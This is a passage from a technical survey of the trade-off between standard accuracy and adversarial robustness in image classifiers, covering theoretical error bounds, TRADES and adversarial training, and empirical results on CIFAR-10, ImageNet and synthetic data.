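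$$\text{excess standard error} = \int_{\text{changed labels}} |p_1 - p_0|\,dx \;\le\; \underbrace{O(r)}_{\text{volume}} \times \underbrace{O(r)}_{\text{difference}} = O(r^2).$$

This explains the quadrupling in the Gaussian example. If the boundary has corners, the same calculation with a strip of width $\sqrt r$ gives a bound of order $r$ on the loss of standard accuracy. A single corner in the plane causes a smaller loss, because labels change only near its tip. The affected area is of order $r$ and the difference in density is of order $\sqrt r$, so the loss is of order $r^{3/2}$.

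### Erasing or retaining a switch

The constant in a square law depends on the distribution and can be very large when the more likely label switches back and forth over short distances. Zhang and colleagues, who named the choice between erasing and keeping such a switch, calculate the loss of standard accuracy for the worst distributions of a given smoothness.

They measure a classifier's excess robust error, which is its robust error minus the ordinary Bayes error. Let $S_r(f)$ again be the probability that the label given by $f$ changes somewhere within $r$ of an input. For every classifier and every distribution,

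$$\tfrac12\big(\text{excess standard error} + S_r(f)\big) \le \text{excess robust error} \le \text{excess standard error} + S_r(f).$$

We get the upper limit by subtracting the Bayes error from both sides of the earlier bound, which limits the robust error to at most the standard error plus $S_r(f)$. We can check the lower limit one input at a time. Suppose the more likely label at $x$ has probability $\tfrac12 + \Delta$. If $f$ gives a single label to everything within $r$ of $x$, an attacker cannot change the label, so the excess robust and standard errors at $x$ are equal. If both labels occur within $r$, the attacker always succeeds, and the excess robust error at $x$ is $1 - (\tfrac12 - \Delta) = \tfrac12 + \Delta$. The sum in brackets is then at most $1 + 2\Delta$, so half of it is no larger than the excess robust error.

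$S_r(f)$ is easier to bound than the boundary error because, for a given classifier, it depends only on where the inputs lie and not on their labels.

The inequality implies a tradeoff in robust classification between $S_r(f)$ and standard error. In the island example, keeping the island increases $S_r(f)$, while erasing it increases standard error.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same comparison to smoother data. Suppose that the likelier label switches within an interval of width $h$, and that the probability of the positive label differs from one half by about $h^\beta$ on both sides of the switch. The exponent $\beta$ measures smoothness, and $\beta = 1$ means that the probability changes at a bounded rate. A classifier that erases the switch is wrong on a stretch of width about $h$, where each mistake costs about $h^\beta$, so the total cost is of order $h^{\beta+1}$. A classifier that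 retains it exposes a stretch of width about $r$. Any classifier therefore pays at least about

$$\min(h^{\beta+1},\, r)$$

for each switch.

With $\beta = 1$, erasing a switch adds less error than keeping it if the switch is narrower than about $\sqrt r$. At $r = 0.01$ this width is 0.1, five times the width $2r$ below which a region on the line can always be erased. The labels near such a switch are close to a coin toss, so predicting the more likely label there adds little accuracy.

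The total cost depends on how many switches the data can contain. Zhang and colleagues limit this number with a margin exponent $\alpha$: the probability that the positive label's chance is within $t$ of one half is at most of order $t^\alpha$. Each switch of width $h$ uses up some of this allowance, which leaves room for about $h^{\alpha\beta - 1}$ of them. When $\alpha\beta < 1$, the worst distribution has many switches of the width at which both costs are equal, $h = r^{1/(\beta+1)}$. Multiplying their number by $r$ gives an excess robust error of order

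$$r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

For $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = \tfrac12$, this is $r^{3/4}$, which is much larger than $r$ when $r$ is small. If $\alpha\beta > 1$, the loss in standard accuracy is only of order $r$, as for a single switch. More data cannot remove this loss, because the lower bound holds even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution. If the smoothness differs between directions, the least smooth direction determines the loss.

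### The price of a limit on standard error

Erasing switches lowers robust error by giving up standard accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask how low the robust error can be if the excess standard error must stay within a budget $B$ for every distribution in the class. For $\beta \le 1$ and $\alpha\beta < 1$, they find that the attack contributes an amount of order

$$\begin{cases} r^{\alpha\beta} & \text{if } B \le r^{\beta(1+\alpha)},\\[2pt] r\,B^{-(1-\alpha\beta)/(\beta(1+\alpha))} & \text{if } r^{\beta(1+\alpha)} < B \le r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)},\\[2pt] r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)} & \text{if } B \text{ is larger.} \end{cases}$$

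When the budget $B$ is small, the classifier must keep switches about as narrow as the attack radius, and nearly all the inputs around them are open to attack. A moderate budget lets it erase the narrower switches, so each increase in $B$ reduces the robust error. Once $B$ is large enough to erase every switch worth erasing, increasing it further has no benefit.

The table gives the three regimes for $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = \tfrac12$, with constants left out.

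| Budget $B$ | Excess robust error from the attack | Example at $r = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $r^{3/2}$ | $r^{1/2}$ | 1% for a budget of 0.0001% |
| Between $r^{3/2}$ and $r^{3/4}$ | $r B^{-1/3}$ | 0.3% for a budget of 0.003% |
| Above $r^{3/4}$ | $r^{3/4}$ | 0.1% for a budget of 0.1% |

A learner with only $n$ examples also makes estimation errors, and no method can guarantee an excess standard error below a certain order. Zhang and colleagues work out a one-dimensional case with $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and an attack radius that shrinks as $r = n^{-1/2}$. The lowest guaranteed excess standard error is then of order $n^{-1/2}$.

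Without a budget, the attack contributes $r^{3/4} = n^{-3/8}$ to the excess robust error. This is larger than the estimation error of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the total is of order $n^{-3/8}$. Now suppose that the learner must also keep the best possible order of standard error. The budget $B$ is then a constant times $n^{-1/2}$, which lies in the moderate regime, and the attack contributes

$$r B^{-1/3} \approx n^{-1/2} \cdot n^{1/6} = n^{-1/3}.$$

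Because $n^{-1/3}$ shrinks more slowly than $n^{-3/8}$, no learning method can achieve the best rate for both errors over the whole class of distributions. With a million examples, and ignoring constants, the excess robust error is 0.56% without the budget and 1% with it. The ratio between them is $n^{1/24}$, which in this case grows very slowly, from 1.8 at a million examples to ten at $10^{24}$.

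Zhang and colleagues also simulated data in which the likelier label reverses twice, each time over an interval about 0.1 wide. According to the formula they used, erasing these reversals raises standard error by about 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points. They fitted many classifiers to 3,000 examples and picked the most robust one within each budget. As the theorem predicts, the excess robust error stayed nearly constant for small budgets, fell over an intermediate range and then levelled off.

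Another simulation, with 400 examples and a single switch, compared two ways of choosing how strongly to smooth the classifier, by its standard error and by its error under attack. At larger radii, choosing by the error under attack raised the excess standard error only modestly and kept $S_r(f)$ much lower.

### One distribution or the worst of many

At $r = 10^{-4}$, the square law gives an excess standard error of about $10^{-8}$, whereas the worst case for $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = \tfrac12$ requires about $10^{-3}$ to reach the lowest order of robust error. Both results are correct because Morris and colleagues fix a distribution and let the radius shrink, while Zhang and colleagues fix the radius and then choose the worst distribution for it. When the distribution is fixed, $r$ eventually becomes small compared with every bend and every gap between switches. The worst distribution,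 however, changes with the radius. It has about ten switches of width 0.01 at $r = 10^{-4}$ and about thirty of width 0.001 at $r = 10^{-6}$. No single distribution of the kind that Morris and colleagues study remains the worst as the radius shrinks.

The margin exponent leads to the same conclusion. When the likelier class's lead grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, as Morris and colleagues assume, $\alpha = 1$ on a bounded region. If $\beta = 1$ as well, then $\alpha\beta = 1$ and Zhang and colleagues' trade-off curve no longer applies. In the worst case, the attack makes excess robust error of order $r$ unavoidable, and the Bayes classifier already achieves that order on a fixed distribution of this kind.

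The loss of standard accuracy on a real dataset therefore depends on whether the attack radius is small compared with the distances over which the more likely label changes. Those distances are hard to estimate for photographs, so neither theorem gives the number of percentage points a robust classifier must lose on CIFAR-10.

Neither theorem covers data with zero Bayes error either, because both assume that the data leave no gaps and that the probability of each label changes continuously. Both labels are therefore equally likely at the boundary, and some inputs near it have the less likely label. If the labels are noiseless and the classes touch, every input between the old boundary and the new one is misclassified. The loss of standard accuracy can then be proportional to $r$ instead of $r^2$.

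Frank's example with the middle class is of this type. The outer class is three times as dense as the middle class. At every radius up to $1/8$, the best robust classifier therefore moves both boundaries inwards by $r$ to protect the outer class. Its standard error is $0.4r$, and its robust error is $0.8r$, compared with $1.6r$ for the Bayes classifier. At $r = 0.05$, switching from the Bayes classifier to the robust one raises the standard error from zero to 2% and lowers the robust error from 8% to 4%.

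Frank also gives a general upper limit on the excess standard error for data on a line. The excess is at most $4rMK$ if the Bayes and robust classifiers each label $M$ intervals as positive, matching edges lie within $r$ of each other, and neither weighted density exceeds $K$. Frank proves that some adversarial Bayes classifier has every edge within $r$ of a Bayes edge when the labels are noiseless and the data lie on an interval with a continuous, positive density. But the two classifiers can still have different numbers of intervals, as they do when the robust one erases an island, and then the limit does not apply.

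## Does the accuracy lost in practice come from a limit or from training?

Networks trained for robustness lose a lot of accuracy on photographs, but the theorems do not determine how much of that loss is unavoidable. The classes may be too close together, the training set may be too small, or the training method may produce a worse classifier than the data allow. All three explanations predict this loss, so accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell them apart. Some experiments give better evidence because they change one possible cause at a time.

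### Two training objectives

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a smooth substitute for the error rate, on the training inputs. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbation of each input instead. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, write its objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

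where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\ell$ for the loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program searches for a bad perturbation of every input at every step. With a common choice of search, this makes a training step nine times as expensive as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

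TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, treats the two parts of the robust error separately. For labels $+1$ and $-1$ and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is a loss that is small for large positive numbers. The first term penalises wrong labels on unperturbed inputs. The second penalises changes of label near $x$, whatever the true label is, and so stands in for the boundary error. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. On the data with alternating stripes, the solution tends to the Bayes classifier as $\lambda$ grows and to a constant classifier as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

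Neither objective creates a trade-off by itself. Suppose the classes are more than $2r$ apart and $\phi$ is the hinge loss, $\phi(t) = \max(1-t, 0)$. Then some score has the right sign and stays at least a fixed distance from zero at every point an attacker can reach. Multiplying that score by a large enough constant makes both terms of the TRADES objective exactly zero. With classes this far apart, any loss of standard accuracy must therefore come from the finite sample, the network's design or imperfect minimisation.

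### The size of the gap

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's entries with ordinary networks. The table gives the most robust entry for each dataset and radius.

| Dataset and radius | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy of the best ordinary network |
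|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

These four networks led in July 2026, although they all date from 2024. The 71% that Frank quotes for CIFAR-10 is an earlier record.

The CIFAR-10 leader has a robust error of 24.7% at 8/255, made up of a standard error of 6.4% and a boundary error of 18.3%. Most of its failures are therefore on images that it labels correctly when they are unperturbed. On ImageNet, standard error accounts for more than half of the robust error (21.2 of 37.9 percentage points). AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so the true boundary errors may be larger.

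The last column exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness because the best ordinary networks also differ from the robust ones in design and training data. When Bunzel matched each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap in standard accuracy fell from 12.0 to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and from 17.9 to 8.5 points on ImageNet. The gap disappears for the leader at the $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, but the closest ordinary network with a published accuracy is smaller than the robust one. MixedNUTS, a mixture of an accurate and a robust network, loses the least standard accuracy of the robust classifiers at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, scoring 4.3 points below the best ordinary network.

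### Robust on the training images only

Yang and colleagues trained networks with six methods to find out why practice falls short of their existence theorem. That theorem uses scores that change slowly near the data, so they measured the steepness of each network's scores, defined as the largest change per unit of perturbation, averaged over test images. The table shows five of the methods on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031. The second and third penalise steep or strongly curved losses without training on attacked images.

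| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, new images | Robust accuracy, training images | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 29 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.4% | 22.1% | 26.6% | 95 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, strong weight on robustness | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 13 |

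The most robust networks were also the smoothest, which is consistent with the theorem. But a network trained with gradient regularisation was almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one and only half as robust. Smoothness alone is a poor measure of robustness, since dividing all scores by ten makes them ten times smoother without changing any predicted label. An input is protected when the correct class's score has a large lead relative to how steeply the scores change.

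The adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 93.5% of its training images but on only 43.5% of new ones. It was evidently large enough to fit the training set robustly, and the minimisation worked. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust training methods generalise badly and that the trade-off comes from these methods and is not inherent.

The first conclusion follows from the numbers, but the second doesn't follow from them alone. CIFAR-10 images with random labels are still far enough apart for a flexible network to fit them all robustly, yet no classifier can predict the labels of new images better than chance. A limit in the data can therefore produce the same pattern as a training set that is too small.

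Dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalisation, switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN it raised the standard accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, while ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7%. The gap in robust accuracy between training and new images shrank from 33 to 8 points. So the training procedure had caused part of the loss on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and every robust method stayed at least seven points below ordinary training in standard accuracy. That remainder could come from the data, the sample or the method. (Yang and colleagues used a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so their robust accuracies are not comparable with those on RobustBench.)

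On MNIST at radius 0.1, a loss of standard accuracy could be traced to the size of the network. With a small network, the strongest version of TRADES lowered standard accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%, and accuracy on the training images was just as low. With a larger network, the same method reached a standard accuracy of 99.6%, slightly higher than with ordinary training, and a robust accuracy of 98.7%.

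### How perturbed copies can mislead

Training on perturbed inputs can reduce accuracy even when a perfect robust predictor exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. In their setting, outputs contain no noise and perturbations never change the correct output, so the true rule has zero standard and zero robust error. There are fewer examples than coefficients, so many rules fit the data, and the learner picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest Euclidean length.

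Their three-dimensional example shows the effect once we fill in numbers. The features are independent Gaussians with mean 0, where the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 10. The true output is $x_1 + x_3$. The attacker may add $t\,(1, 1, -1)$ for any $t$ between $-1$ and $1$, which leaves $x_1 + x_3$ unchanged. The only labelled input is $(0,0,1)$, with output 1.

| Training data | Learned rule | Standard error | Robust error |
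|---|---|---|---|
| The labelled input | $x_3$ | 1 | 3.60 |
| The labelled input and its perturbed copies | $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3$ | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| The same, plus unlabelled inputs | $0.91x_1 + 0.09x_2 + x_3$ | 0.09 | 0.09 |

(The errors are mean squared errors.) The perturbed copies include $(1,1,0)$, which also has output 1. The learner can infer from them that the first two coefficients add up to 1, but not how the 1 is divided between them. It divides the 1 equally, which gives weight to the second feature, where mistakes add ten times as much to the error because the feature varies widely. Robustness improves and standard accuracy falls, as in a real trade-off, although the true rule has no error of either kind. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this harm cannot occur if all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, or if the examples and their copies determine every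 coefficient.

The remedy in the last row is robust self-training. In general, this method trains an ordinary predictor, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and then trains robustly on all the data. In the regression problem, it starts from the rules that fit the labelled data and whose predictions don't change under the perturbations, and picks the one closest to the ordinary predictor on the unlabelled inputs. Those inputs show that the second feature varies a lot, so the chosen rule puts little weight on it. With unlimited unlabelled data, the theorem guarantees a standard error no higher than the ordinary predictor's and a robust error equal to the standard error.

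The same method recovered much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adversarial training gave a standard accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%, compared with 95.2% and 0.8% for ordinary training. With 500,000 unlabelled images, the adversarially trained network reached 91.8% and 58.5%. An ordinary network trained on the same extra images reached a standard accuracy of 96.4%, so a gap of 4.6 points remained. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, robust training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%, even without unlabelled images.

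These results make sample size a credible cause of the lost accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew, and they suggest that it would vanish with infinite data. The trend is consistent with that prediction, but equally consistent with a gap that levels off above zero. Their theorem assumes that a perfect robust predictor exists, which is disputed for photographs.

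### Images from a known generator

Comparing a trained network with the Bayes classifier for the same data would be a more direct test. This requires images with computable probabilities, which rules out most image-generating networks. Richardson and Weiss model images as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, each described by a small number of underlying factors. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) uses their model for MNIST digits because it produces realistic images and makes the Bayes classifier computable. If the Bayes classifier for such images is robust and a network trained on them is not, a conflict in the data cannot explain the network's fragility. A shortage of training examples still could, and the model's images may lack the awkward cases found in real photographs.

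In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used a task with no shortage of training examples. A program draws random curves as 60-by-60-pixel images, and a network must decide whether each curve crosses itself. The program can generate as many curves as needed and compute the correct label for each. Kindermans and Staats trained a standard network on 66 million of these images without repeating any.

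Training on more ordinary images raised the network's accuracy on new images from 89.35%, with about 33,000 training images, to 98.75%, but did not make it robust. Its accuracy fell to 12.86% under $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.15, which are very hard to see. The mistakes under attack were often obvious to a person and occurred on all kinds of curves. By contrast, about half of the network's mistakes on unperturbed images involved curves that a tiny adjustment would have moved into the other class.

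Kindermans and Staats then let the attack change the curve instead of the pixels, which confined it to images that the program can draw. Accuracy fell only to 94.8%. They infer that the original attack works by producing images outside this set, where training had not constrained the network. To test this, they added random noise to the training images, which spread the data over the surrounding space. The network trained on these images had 92.84% accuracy under the original attack. Its standard accuracy must have been at least as high, so gaining this robustness lowered standard accuracy by at most 5.9 points.

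So for this task, the same kind of network could be both accurate and fairly robust, but ordinary training did not find such a solution. The robust error could not have been zero, because some curves almost cross themselves and the two classes touch. However, few images lie that close to the boundary.

The authors do not expect training with noise to work as well on photographs, where it had been much less effective in earlier experiments. When they doubled the height and width of their images, and the $\ell_2$ radius to match, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%, even though the unperturbed task had become easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found larger images easier to attack in their resolution experiments. The space around the data grows quickly with dimension, so covering it with noisy examples takes more and more data.

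A smaller experiment also found fragility in directions the data do not constrain. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images, which raised a network's standard accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, but resetting the inserted pixels afterwards restored it to 86.25%. The attack therefore worked mainly through pixels that carry no information about the label. This is weak evidence about the trade-off, because the original network already had a robust accuracy of only 0.01%. The attack also did not account for the reset, and one that did would have concentrated on the original pixels.

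### More data and larger networks

If too few examples cause the loss, increasing their number should reduce it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with networks of 6 to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million artificial images from several image generators. They fitted formulas that predict a network's loss under attack from its size and its training data. For perfect artificial images, one of these formulas is

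$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ remains.

The fit showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of its training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, was almost one point more robust. The best network in the study, trained on 500 million images, reached a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

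These figures are good evidence that most of the standard accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 is avoidable. Raghunathan and colleagues' TRADES network, trained on the original 50,000 images, had a standard accuracy of only 84.0%. More data and a larger network recovered almost ten points and raised robust accuracy as well, which could not have happened if the original loss were unavoidable. An ordinary network would also benefit from extra data and size, so the comparison does not rule out some remaining loss.

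The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however large the network and dataset become. Approaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than $10^{21}$ for the best network. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark. But $E$ describes one family of networks under one training method, and a different design could have a lower $E$. The prediction also extends the fitted curve over many orders of magnitude, so a small error in the curve's shape would move the plateau.

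Prach and Lampert found steady gains from more CIFAR-10 data. They kept the total computation fixed by repeating the images of smaller training sets more often, so the gains did not come from longer training. Increasing only the computation helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

The architecture mattered surprisingly little. After long training, a convolutional network and a plain fully connected one were about equally robust, although convolution helps greatly in ordinary image classification. The architecture that had reached 61.7% guaranteed accuracy reached 93.2% standard accuracy when Prach and Lampert trained it with a different loss. It can therefore achieve either goal separately, but they never obtained both at once, and the experiment does not show whether enough data would make that possible. The curves still rise with more data, and it is unclear where the improvement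 ends.

### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the predicted plateau occurs because some attacked images no longer match their labels. They collected the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network and asked three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 to classify them. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set. Some were unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

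The three people averaged about 64% on the 2,629 images. If they would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The agreement may be a coincidence. The people scored only about 25 points higher on the unperturbed versions of these images, so roughly three of their ten points of error on the full test set are unrelated to the attack. The attack was also designed to fool the network. A different network would have produced different images, and an attack designed to fool people might lower their score further. Three labellers from the team that proposed the explanation are also too few to settle exactly how much of the lost accuracy comes from a limit.

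Even so, the study casts doubt on the common argument that human vision proves a perfect robust classifier is possible. Both Raghunathan and colleagues and Prach and Lampert use this argument, but it fails at 8/255 if people misread several percent of the attacked images.

The misread images do not prove the opposite either. Suppose an attack turns a photograph of a cat into a picture that everyone calls a dog. Under the robust error, the correct answer is still "cat", and a classifier can give that answer without making a mistake elsewhere unless a real photograph of a dog lies within the same radius of the altered picture. No two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are close enough for that. A classifier might therefore score 100% on this benchmark, but it would have to label such altered pictures differently from the way people do.
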